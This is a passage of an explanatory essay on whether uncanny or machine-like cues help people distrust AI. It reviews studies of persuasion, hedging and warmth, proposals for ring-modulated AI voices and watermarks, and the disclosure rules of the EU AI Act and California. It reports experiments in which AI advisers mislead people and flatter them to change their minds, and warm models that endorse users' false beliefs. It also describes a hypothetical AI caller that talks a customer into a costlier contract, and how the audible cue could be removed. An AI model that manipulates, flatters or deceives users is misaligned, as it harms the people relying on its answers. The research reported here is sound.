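Jones and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with success in 3,563 conversations, and flattery had the strongest association. The odds that an AI adviser changed someone's mind were about 1.8 times higher if it flattered them, after allowing for its other tactics. This doesn't show that flattery caused the change, because participants who were already changing their minds may have attracted more praise. But the association was even stronger when the flattery came in the adviser's first message, before it had much to react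 to. Models differed widely in how often they flattered participants. GPT-4.5 did so in 40 percent of comparable conversations and GPT-5 in 8 percent.

The advisers' reasoning contained better clues to falsehood, none of them eerie. When an AI defended a wrong answer, it used less mathematics and appealed less often to general principles such as scientific laws. It was also more likely to open with a phrase like "I get why you'd think that". A participant who knew these patterns could have used them to spot wrong answers, much as experienced readers recognise AI text by the words that chatbots overuse.

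Here too, participants often followed an adviser they reported distrusting. In the first experiment, they rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed it 61 percent of the time on the last question. They also could not tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading, and rated the two explanations almost equally. Someone who thinks a manipulative adviser is merely mistaken may check its facts but not consider whose interests it serves.

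### Confident wording and hedges

A chatbot could help users decide which answers to distrust by expressing doubt about those it is likely to get wrong. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes an experiment in which three master's students at Aalborg University had 24 people ask a chatbot 20 yes/no questions, which it answered in a confident or an uncertain style. Participants trusted the confident answers more, although one said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." With so few people, the experiment can only suggest that the effect varies from person to person.

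It matters more which answers people doubt. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a human described a piece and an AI chose one. In most versions, viewers could not see the chosen piece and had to judge the choice from the AI's message. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78 percent of its wrong choices and could not tell right from wrong at all. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece to every message, and an expression of doubt to the messages about wrong choices, viewers accepted 36 percent of the wrong choices and 74 percent of the correct ones, which implies a d′ of about 1.

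But placing those hedges required knowing which choices were wrong, information the AI did not have. In another version, the researchers placed the same hedges where the AI's uncertainty was greatest. Viewers followed these hedges but did not make better decisions, because the uncertainty was a poor guide to error. Given one wrong choice and one correct one, the AI was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55 percent of the time. Much like an eerie voice, hedges placed almost at random make people warier of both right and wrong answers.

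More detailed displays of uncertainty have not solved this problem. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 Americans answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. They could follow the links it gave or search the web.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
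| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 0.90 |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 0.87 |
| Shading on uncertain words | 89% | 57% | 1.02 |

The d′ values are calculated from the percentages, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Shading individual words made people agree more with the model overall, whereas a warning should make them agree less. None of the displays improved the accuracy of people's final answers. People also seem to have used the scores for each reasoning step as a substitute for checking. Those who saw the scores followed links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent for those who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed partly because language models are often confident when they are wrong.

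The same hedge can also mean different things to different users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English, but that Japanese speakers discount the hedges more. Their risk of relying on a wrong answer was 1.5 times that of English speakers. A designer who tuned a chatbot's hedging for English speakers could therefore leave Japanese speakers too confident in its answers.

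*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. Where an answer contained a checkable claim and the user responded to it, 28.7 percent of users' replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Uncertain wording was slightly more associated with requests for support than with disputes. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show whether users were doubting the wrong ones. About 32 percent of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent gave a written-out web address, so users often had no link for checking the authority.

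### Warmth

A warm manner does more to make a chatbot seem human than to make it seem trustworthy. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 interactions in total with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. On a seven-point scale, trust was 2.3 points higher for the most competent version than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the coldest. Perceived human-likeness rose by 1.3 points with warmth and hardly at all with competence. Users trusted the chatbot slightly more when it showed that it understood their feelings, but not when it claimed to share them.

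This agrees with the ten-country experiment in which a more human-like chatbot received no more money in a trust game. People ought to respond to competence, but the result is less reassuring than it sounds because the researchers had instructed the least competent version to perform badly, and users could see that it did. A fluent chatbot that gives the wrong year for a treaty still looks competent.

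When a chatbot's mistakes are harder to see, warmth can make people more likely to accept them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm than if it was neutral. They were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on their prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and hardly on the answer. Some people always checked and others never did, which suggests general distrust in some people and general trust in others.

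Warmth may even be a sign of error. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points when five models were trained to sound warmer. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. In a statement on the published study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) put that increase at 40 percent. A man who writes that he is miserable and wrongly thinks his medicine is poisoning him would be more likely to get agreement from a warmer model.

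The comparison is between versions of the same model, so it doesn't prove that the friendliest chatbot on the market is the least accurate. But if some chatbots seem awkward only because nobody trained them to be charming, uneasy users could leave a more accurate chatbot for a less accurate one.

### Disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a standing notice that they can make mistakes. *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, tested a similar warning on 508 German adults, who read a chatbot's explanation of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Afterwards, 55 percent failed a question about the warning, but excluding them made no real difference to the results.

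The chatbot's explanation was factually correct, so a more effective warning would have made people distrust accurate information. A notice attached to every answer could make users more cautious overall, like the user who goes from following 80 percent of all advice to 50 percent, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

Timing had more effect than the warning. In a second experiment with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues showed the same information either all at once or gradually, as a chat with typing indicators. People found the source more objective and trustworthy when the text appeared gradually, whether the source was presented as a chatbot or a scientist, even though the pace of the text has no bearing on whether it is true.

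Discovering real mistakes affects trust more than reading about possible ones, but it doesn't affect everyone's. In a survey mostly of Germans and Swiss, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) found that 49 percent of chatbot users said hallucinations (plausible but false output) had not changed their trust, while 31 percent reported a significant loss. About one in ten adjusted their trust to the stakes. This selectiveness is sensible because it puts the checking where a mistake would do the most harm, and users don't need to sense which answers are wrong.

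The survey also gives a rare indication of how people catch such errors. Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Only 5 percent mentioned intuition or common sense, which suggests that few were alerted by a feeling that something was wrong. However, a vague feeling may have prompted some of them to look more closely, and people can describe only the errors they caught.

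### What an odd manner can reveal

Some kinds of oddness do signal an error. If a chatbot contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is false. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people use this clue. Its 604 participants agreed with consistent answers 85 percent of the time and with inconsistent ones 62 percent. Whether an answer was correct made no reliable difference, and if anything, participants agreed more often with wrong answers (80 percent) than with right ones (71 percent).

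Before the task, some participants watched a short video that presented language models as machines. They accepted only 57 percent of the inconsistent answers but trusted consistent ones as much as other participants did. This is close to the selective distrust that the fourth premise requires, and it came from information about the technology rather than from an eerie feeling. However, it did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones, because Chen and colleagues had made inconsistency equally common in both.

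Even a real contradiction may not change someone's mind. In a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT first dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. Participants gave ChatGPT's changing answers as one reason for losing confidence, but after questioning the chatbot further, they changed their own answers in only 3 of 47 cases.

An awkward voice or phrase, by contrast, usually has nothing to do with the facts. When separate software speaks a voice agent's replies, it will read a correct dose and a fatal one in the same strange rhythm. Text can also be odd for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The deliberately "uncanny" chatbot that students disliked used the same model as the human-like one, GPT-4o, with different instructions. If every answer sounds equally odd, the oddness cannot help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

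A pause might lead listeners to distrust incorrect answers in particular if a system took longer over questions it was likely to get wrong. Listeners would then have to distinguish that pause from one caused by a slow connection.

Awkwardness could still be a sign that a system is less accurate overall, since a company that uses outdated speech software may also use an outdated language model. Suppose that awkward systems are right 70 percent of the time and smooth ones 85 percent. A user who can choose should then prefer a smooth one, but a user who has only an awkward one and ignores it loses 70 right answers for every 30 wrong ones she avoids. Nobody seems to have measured whether awkwardness and accuracy are linked in this way, and the link would not apply to fraudsters who use good voices.

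A user can learn from feedback that one adviser is usually right and another usually wrong, which is far more than she can learn from an odd voice. But if she learns only that her chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, she still doesn't know which answers to reject. She needs a clue that varies from one answer to the next, such as a hedge on the answers more likely to be wrong, or she has to check the answers herself.

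## Proposals to make machines sound and write like machines

In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of a computer system called Duplex telephoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The people who answered apparently had no idea they were talking to a machine. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" that Google had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive them (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*). Within days Google promised that Duplex would disclose that it was a machine. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* describes the cautious testing that followed.

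In *Google Duplex*, Google engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) give a more innocent reason for the hesitations. An "uh" signaled that the system was still processing, and conversations with such sounds seemed more natural in their user studies. They also sometimes delayed the reply to a complicated sentence because an instant answer sounded wrong. But a soft beep could also signal processing, without suggesting a person gathering her thoughts. In the scam-call experiment by Bhatti and colleagues, listeners did take hesitations as a sign of humanity, and most listeners judged six of the eight AI clips to be human.

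Several writers want designers to give machines features that nobody would mistake for a person's. The sixth premise of the protection argument is that a deliberate cue like this could replace the natural one, which is fading. Such a cue could help people recognise honest companies' machines, but it would do little against a fraudster who leaves it out. Nobody seems to have tested the best-known version on listeners.

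### A red flag for machines

Three years before the Duplex demonstration, the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag law" in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015). The law would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. Even if Duplex had introduced itself as an AI, it might still have broken the design requirement by saying "um" throughout the call.

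The red flag comes from Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person carrying one to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh concedes that the act restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. Parliament dropped the rule in 1896. Walsh defends only the idea behind the rule, that people deserve a warning while they are still adjusting to a new technology, and accepts that society might later repeal a law about AI too.

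California's rule on toy guns is a closer parallel. Since 2004, toy guns displayed in public there have had to be transparent or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real ones. The toys still work as toys, but Walsh admits that some machines would lose more from such a rule, such as characters in interactive fiction and robot companions for the elderly. He thinks the reasons against deception outweigh these losses.

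### Why a ring modulator

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Barath Raghavan proposed a specific sound to mark AI speech. They argue that labels are not enough because AI speech comes in so many forms, and people may hear only a second of it. If a ten-minute recording opens with a three-second announcement that the voice is artificial, a one-second excerpt chosen at random has only about a 1 in 200 chance of including any of it. Listeners also have to understand the language of a spoken label. Schneier and Raghavan therefore wanted a cue that runs through all of the speech, works in every language and does not limit what the system can say.

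Schneier and Raghavan chose the ring modulator, a device that multiplies a voice by a steady low tone. The makers of *Doctor Who* used one in the 1960s to turn actors' voices into Dalek voices, with a tone of about 30 Hz (cycles per second), and audiences have associated the effect with robots ever since. It takes little computing power and works in real time. Schneier and Raghavan ask responsible companies to add it to every AI voice, with a standard frequency of perhaps 30 to 80 Hz and a strength of at least 20 percent, but leave the exact settings to the industry. They made their own samples with a 50-line program written by Anthropic's Claude.

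Multiplying two tones produces two new ones, at the sum and the difference of their frequencies. For a 200 Hz component of a voice and a 50 Hz tone, with t as time in seconds:

cos(2π × 200t) × cos(2π × 50t) = ½ cos(2π × 150t) + ½ cos(2π × 250t)

A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has components at 200, 400, 600 Hz and higher, and the ear blends them into one sound because they are all multiples of 200. Modulation replaces each component with two others, one 50 Hz below it and one 50 Hz above, so the new components lie at 150, 250, 350, 450, 550 and 650 Hz. None of these is a multiple of 200, and the result sounds metallic. An ordinary telephone line cuts off most sound below about 300 Hz, but the higher pairs would still get through.

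At full strength, the effect would replace the natural voice altogether. If "20 percent" means the share of the output that comes from the modulated voice, then with m as that share:

output = (1 − m) × voice + m × voice × tone

When m is 0.2, the 200 Hz component keeps 80 percent of its original amplitude, and the new components at 150 and 250 Hz have 10 percent each. The listener still hears mostly the ordinary voice, with a slight roughness. Even at 30 Hz, the tone completes 30 cycles a second, so a very short clip would carry the cue.

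### Whether listeners would recognise the effect

Schneier and Raghavan expected people to "catch on quickly", but there seems to be no published test of whether listeners identify a ring-modulated voice as a machine's. The closest thing to one is readers' comments on the samples published with their essay. Four readers thought the samples sounded like a poor connection, bad sampling or too much compression. A reader with imperfect hearing found the stronger sample almost too garbled to follow, although Schneier and Raghavan say the effect leaves speech intelligible. Another said it hurt to listen through headphones.

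These readers chose to comment, and the samples were a first attempt. Still, it would be a serious fault if listeners mistook the sound for a bad phone line. They would not learn that the speaker was a machine, and they might suspect that real people with poor connections were machines.

The eeriest of the five voices in the Linz experiment was the one with a metallic echo, which is a different effect from ring modulation. Still, the result suggests that a robotic cue might bring back the unease that better technology has removed. Rosenberg, who wanted virtual humans to disturb people, would count this as a success. Schneier and Raghavan would consider it a side effect, since they only want people to know what is talking.

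Other sounds might mark a voice as artificial more effectively than a ring modulator. Commenters suggested a flat monotone, or less expression than most people have. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a workshop report, also recommends making many artificial voices clearly identifiable, because human-like ones lead people to overestimate a machine's abilities. But it warns against giving every machine the same manner, since a robot that talks to a small child should not sound like one at the scene of a disaster. A ring modulator would at least let designers vary everything else about the voice.

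### Less human wording

Text has no sound to distort, so designers have to change the words. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) asked 350 Americans to read replies from language models, mark whatever seemed human-like and rewrite the replies to seem less human-like. Two people read each of 700 replies, and at least one of them found something human-like in about 80 percent of the replies. The researchers sorted the changes, along with suggestions from earlier papers, into 28 types.

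| What the participant changed | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| A personal taste | "My favorite movie is" | "An iconic movie is" |
| Eagerness | "I'm ready!" | "Prepared for input." |
| A claim to human experience | "I've never seen a homeless person." | "AI tools do not inhabit the physical world." |
| A claim to take part in public life | "I voted for" | "AI systems cannot vote" |

Some of the changes did not work. One participant changed a claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 to a claim to have been a "young AI" in those years, which still gives the machine an invented youth.

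Hesitation is harder to deal with. Participants deleted words such as "maybe" from some replies because doubt seemed human, but added them to others that sounded too opinionated. A chatbot could drop "hmm, let me think" without loss, because the phrase only imitates hesitation, but a parent needs to be told "This dose may be wrong for a child." If designers removed every expression of doubt to make a chatbot more machine-like, they would also remove the hedges that might help users recognize which answers to distrust.

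Cheng and colleagues did not test whether rewriting the replies changed how much people relied on them. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed such changes, only five had tested whether the changes made the text seem less human.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, went further and trained a model to write this way. They first needed a measure of how human a text sounds, and used the older language model GPT-2 to estimate which words were likely to introduce it:

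human-like tone = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) ÷ P("it said" + text)]

P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the whole phrase. "Hello!" scores above zero, because people say it far more often than things do, while computer code scores below zero. The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including many where people had chosen between two replies. The preferred replies sounded slightly less human on average, and the largest gap in any dataset was about 4 percent. Greetings were an exception, perhaps because few people like mechanical ones such as "State your query."

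They then trained Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human one. On another 500 prompts, raters preferred the new version in 40 percent of cases and the original in 36 percent, a gap that could be chance. Some missed the friendliness, while others liked getting more information in fewer words or disliked an AI saying sorry when it cannot feel sorry. People therefore seem to like a less human style about as much in single replies, though someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might miss the warmth more.

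Text with little human tone would not identify its author as a machine, however, because people also write that way in encyclopedia entries and letters from the tax office. Impersonal wording can remove false claims about having a human life, but readers would still need a label to be sure whether a machine wrote the text.

*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that models reveal they are AI when a user asks directly, in text or speech, while leaving some room for role-play. Unlike putting an AI voice through a ring modulator, this doesn't change how the voice sounds. But it helps only people who already suspect they are dealing with an AI, and they can't ask a recording or a product review.

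### Marks that only software can detect

Companies can also mark AI speech with a watermark, a pattern that software can detect but people can't hear. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025) describes methods that slightly alter the length of speech sounds or the rise and fall of the pitch. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) presents AudioSeal, a system that can also show which parts of a longer recording are artificial, such as a fake sentence inserted into a real interview.

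Some watermarks survive interference much better than others. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that software detected the WavMark watermark in 89 percent of clean clips from one speech generator, but in only 3 percent of clips with added white noise at a hundredth of the speech's power. AudioSeal's watermark survived that noise in every clip, and it survived noise at a tenth of the speech's power in 92 percent of clips.

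Even a perfect watermark helps someone on a phone call only if the phone or the network checks for it and warns them. Listeners can hear the effect of a ring modulator without any equipment. But a watermark does not annoy customers or make speech harder to follow, so companies have less reason to resist it. Companies could use both: an audible effect for the person on the call, and a hidden watermark for a bank or court that examines the recording afterwards.

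### Criminals and imitators

One objection is that criminals will not mark their AI voices. One of Schneier's readers compared the proposal to the "evil bit", an old internet joke in which malicious data is labeled as malicious. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers will get around any standard, but reply that most AI voices will come from major companies' popular services, where people should know that they are talking to a machine.

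If those services added the effect automatically, fraudsters would have to remove it or use other software. The second option might cost them something, because players of the 2026 listening game caught more of the fakes from some open systems than from commercial ones. But removing the effect looks easy at the proposed strength. The formula for the output can also be written as

output = voice × (1 − m + m × tone)

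The tone swings between −1 and 1, so with m at 0.2 the bracket varies between 0.6 and 1. Because the bracket never reaches zero, anyone who knows the tone's frequency and timing can divide by it and recover the original voice. The same is true with m at 0.4, where the bracket falls no lower than 0.2. When m is 0.5 or more, the bracket reaches zero and some of the voice is lost. A competent programmer can therefore undo a cue gentle enough for everyday use, although compression on the line might leave traces of it.

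People can also imitate the cue, as the actors who voiced the Daleks did. A fraudster posing as a bank's automated line could put his own voice through a ring modulator to sound more official. The rule about toy guns has a similar weakness, since a robber can paint a real gun orange.

### People who speak through machines

Some people who cannot speak use a device that reads out what they type, sometimes in an AI-generated voice. This voice can be part of who they are, and *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) is about its place in their cultural and linguistic identity. If every synthetic voice had to sound robotic, these users would sound like machines on the phone, and some of the people they called would hang up.

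Walsh's wording covers only autonomous systems, those with some freedom to act independently, so it seems to exempt a device that reads out typed sentences. Schneier and Raghavan's standard for "all talking AIs" could make the same exception, but cases in between would be harder to settle. For example, Leviathan and Matias suggested that Duplex could make calls for people with impaired hearing, who would decide what to book while the machine chose the words. One of Schneier's readers proposed that systems describe such arrangements, for example by saying that an AI is translating for a person who does not speak the language. This is more informative than a buzz, but a fraudster could give the same explanation falsely.

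### Getting used to the cue, and paying for it

People would probably get used to a robotic sound. It would then stop protecting them if it worked by making them uneasy, but this need not matter if they only have to recognise it, as they do a phone's engaged tone. The larger risk is that the signs of a machine change meaning. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants remarked that the word "I" is inherently human, "though it could be different someday". Signs that depend on wording may change in this way as people grow up with chatbots, whereas an artificial sound would keep its meaning as long as few humans made it.

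Companies have a more immediate reason to object. MediaPost's *AI Robotic Voices Shut Down Humans* reports a study by Askable Labs, published in July 2026, in which a robotic sound was listeners' biggest complaint about AI voices. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people often engaged more with a chatbot when it was more human-like. A company that added a ring modulator while its rivals did not could expect to lose customers. An appeal to responsible companies is therefore unlikely to succeed without a rule that binds every company.

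The loss might be smaller than these findings suggest. Askable also found that emotion and tone predicted listeners' preferences better than how human a voice sounded, so people may accept a plainly artificial voice if it is expressive. Human touches can also put people off. One of Schneier's readers stopped playing the unmodified sample because the AI's imitation of casual speech made him uncomfortable. When someone suggested this was the uncanny valley, he disagreed and said it was more like listening to a car salesman.

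### What an unmarked voice would suggest

If all legitimate automated calls sounded robotic, people might conclude that any caller who sounds human is safe. Suppose a man gets 1,000 calls, 800 from honest people, 190 from legitimate automated systems and 10 from automated systems that fraudsters use to pose as his relatives. All 190 legitimate systems adopt a robotic sound, and so do 4 of the fraudulent ones, because they use services that add it automatically. He now gets 806 calls without the robotic sound, and 6 of them are fraudulent.

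| | Any caller, before the cue | Caller without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the caller is human | 80% | 99.3% |
| Chance that the caller is honest | 99% | 99.3% |

If machine voices are made to sound robotic, the absence of that sound is strong evidence that a caller is human but almost no evidence that it is safe to send money. Someone who confuses the two could end up worse off than before. Suppose a man gets 10 fraudulent calls from voices claiming to be his daughter. Without the robotic sound, he checked half of them and lost money on the other 5. With it, 4 of the calls fail because he knows his daughter doesn't sound like that. If he still checks half of the remaining 6, he loses money on only 3. But if the human-sounding voices reassure him so much that he checks fewer than one in six, he loses money on more than 5.

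The margin shrinks if fewer fraudsters use services that add the cue. If only 1 fraudulent call in 10 had it, he would lose more than before if he checked fewer than 44 percent of the other nine, which is barely below his old rate. A reader of Schneier's blog made this objection without the arithmetic, writing that the rule would protect people from "honest" corporations and leave them more vulnerable to criminals. Whether it would leave them more vulnerable depends on how they interpret a missing cue, which nobody seems to have measured either. Public advice could tell people that the cue means a machine and that its absence means nothing, though the second point is harder to remember.

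### Whether a machine-like manner lowers trust

Even a cue that everyone recognised might not make people more careful, because many expect machines to be accurate. Some of the Americans who rewrote chatbot replies corrected spelling and arithmetic to make the text less human, apparently because they saw mistakes as a human trait.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) found that this expectation can raise trust. In the study, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions. Each version of the article described the chatbot in machine-like terms (precise and objective), human-like terms (warm and empathetic) or neither, and stressed either the risks or the benefits of AI. The table shows how much the machine-like and human-like descriptions changed trust in AI, on a seven-point scale,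 compared with the neutral version.

| Description of the chatbot | Article about risks | Article about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | −0.12 |

Machine-like wording raised trust only when the article about a chatbot had given participants something to worry about. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that the wording reassured them. That would count against using it as a warning, but the participants never saw the chatbot write anything.

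In a second experiment, 868 people chatted about brain–computer interfaces with one of two bots. "Kai" had a human avatar and a warm style, while "InfoBot" had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. Participants trusted the two about equally but felt more personally connected to Kai, by about half a point out of seven. Some people in both experiments may have answered carelessly. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but relaxed the rule when they found it would remove about three-quarters of the participants.

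TechRadar's *'People don’t trust bad AI voices'* describes a study of more than 10,000 listeners by Vocal Image, an Estonian startup. The study suggests that people stop trusting an AI voice as soon as they realise it is not human. If so, an audible cue that a voice is artificial would make people more cautious, whether or not the voice was being used to deceive them.

The German results suggest that machine-like text weakens users' attachment more than their belief in what it says. It might help a lonely man whose companion app keeps pressing him to buy a more expensive subscription, but it would do less for a woman who asks InfoBot about her medicine and gets the wrong dose in an impersonal sentence.

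## Laws that require machines to identify themselves

Unlike voluntary proposals, the European Union's AI Act binds every company. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required makers of conversational AI to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. American rules cover only some conversations, and China relies mainly on labels. These laws mostly require a statement in words, not a machine-like voice. They can keep an honest company from passing its software off as a person, but they don't make it reveal the goals it has given the software, and they have little effect on fraudsters.

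An example call helps to compare these laws. A woman has complained to her broadband company about a slow connection. An AI called "Bridget", with a warm voice that sounds entirely human, rings her back, apologises, and talks her into a more expensive contract.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 50 divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

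| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only the marking duty, and only for older systems. That extension has now expired.

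The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain in detail how the duties apply in practice, though they do not bind the courts. Their stated aim is to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust by making sure they know about the machine. The argument that uncanniness protects users rests on a similar concern, but the guidelines rely on information rather than unease.

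Whoever developed Bridget, whether a supplier or the broadband company itself, has to build in the disclosure. The call should open with an explicit spoken statement, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". Calling Bridget just an "assistant" would be too vague, and a notice in the terms and conditions would not count. Tones may help people recognise a machine but are not enough by themselves, so putting Bridget's voice through a ring modulator would not replace the spoken statement.

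One announcement is usually enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as complaints handling, financial advice and AI companions. Bridget must also disclose that it is a machine if the woman asks or seems confused about it. An AI agent acting for someone has to say whom it represents as well. This would have applied to Google's Duplex when it called the hair salon.

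The duty to disclose an AI applies only when people interact with it directly. If a human employee reads out sentences that an AI has composed, the company doesn't have to tell the customer about the AI, even if it chose every argument. But if the AI talks to the customer itself, the company must disclose it even when an employee nominally supervises the conversation, because the mere possibility of human intervention does not remove the duty.

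Researchers who build a voice agent solely to study whether people can tell it from a human do not have to disclose that it is a machine, although ordinary research ethics still apply. This exemption could help settle some of the open questions about eerie voices.

### When the machine is supposed to be obvious

Providers can omit the announcement if it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. This exception relies on people noticing that a system seems like a machine, which is becoming harder. The European Commission lists speech patterns and whether the system's voice sounds robotic or human among the factors a provider should consider.

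As synthetic voices become more lifelike, fewer systems should qualify for an exemption from disclosure, so more will have to identify themselves. This is sensible provided that companies judge their own voices realistically. A developer who has listened to a synthetic voice for six months may find its artificial rhythm unmistakable, while a customer hears nothing odd.

The guidelines try to prevent this mistake by limiting the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". They set no percentage, but suppose the standard were that 95 percent of listeners recognised the voice as artificial. In the 2026 listening game, players took about 36 percent of real speakers for machines. If Bridget's customers were equally suspicious, her voice would need a sensitivity score of

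d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.36) ≈ 1.64 + 0.36 = 2.0

The commercial systems in that game scored about 0.65. Few modern voices could meet such a standard by sound alone. But the setting can also make it obvious that the speaker is a machine, even if nothing sounds strange, as when a caller has just pressed 2 for the automated service.

A provider must also consider who might use the service. It can't use the exception if the service is open to the general public, including children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities, who are less likely to recognize a machine. A broadband company serves the general public, so Bridget would have to disclose being a machine even if a typical engineer could tell at once.

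### What the marking rules do for a listener

The marking duty requires marks that software can read. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, asks companies to use both signed metadata (information attached to a file) and a hidden watermark. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies an accepted way to show that they comply with the duty. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

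The woman on the telephone receives no file, so she gets no metadata. A watermark might survive in the sound, but under the guidelines her "first exposure" to this information comes when she decides to check and opens a detection tool. By then she may already have agreed to the contract. The code encourages but doesn't require signatories to get detection built into communication services, which could let a phone warn her during the call. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), signatories' commitment to make different companies' watermark detection work together doesn't start until 2 February 2027.

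Some live calls may not need a watermark. The guidelines exempt real-time content that nobody records, stores or passes on, if marking it isn't technically feasible and people know that AI is producing it. Their examples are video games and virtual reality. A company that records its calls would have trouble claiming this exemption.

The guidelines exempt assistive technology, including customised synthetic voices, from the marking requirement when it only conveys what a disabled person wants to say.

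### Spoken labels for cloned voices

The rules for deepfakes do require a disclosure that listeners can hear. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that resembles existing people, things or events and would falsely seem authentic, which can include cloned voices. The European Commission's guidelines also include realistic people who could plausibly exist, so an invented voice such as Bridget's might count too. The broadband company, as deployer, would then have to make its own disclosure, though none of the guidelines' examples is a customer-service call.

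For audio-only deepfakes, the European Commission's code calls for a short, plain-language disclaimer at the beginning. Long or live recordings should repeat the disclaimer at intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions. Repeating it partly answers Schneier and Raghavan's objection that an excerpt can lose its label, though a short clip could still fall between two disclaimers.

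The code also lets a company replace the spoken disclaimer with an earcon, a short audio signal with a fixed meaning, if it teaches the public what the signal means. A task force is meant to develop a common audio signal for the EU. Such a signal would identify a machine much as Schneier and Raghavan wanted, but it would accompany the voice without changing it. For now, a sound can replace words on a deepfake recording but not at the start of a live AI conversation. The difference makes some sense, since someone on a live call may have to decide what to do before learning what an unfamiliar beep means.

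### American rules that miss the call

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies to automated accounts online, so it appears not to cover ordinary telephone calls such as Bridget's.

Even if Bridget sold the contract through a website chat, the company would break the law only if it intended to mislead the customer about the bot's identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. A bot that posed as a human but described the contract accurately might therefore be legal. A company that discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

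California's companion-chatbot law, in force since January 2026, doesn't require proof of such intent. An operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The operator must also give users it knows to be minors a reminder at least every three hours during continuing use. The law excludes bots used only for customer service.

California's test also depends on how artificial the machine seems, but it requires disclosure only if a reasonable person would be misled, whereas Europe requires it unless the machine is obviously a machine. Suppose that 60 percent of people recognise a companion's voice as artificial. That clearly leaves enough doubt to require a notice in Europe, but a Californian operator could argue that a reasonable person would recognise it too.

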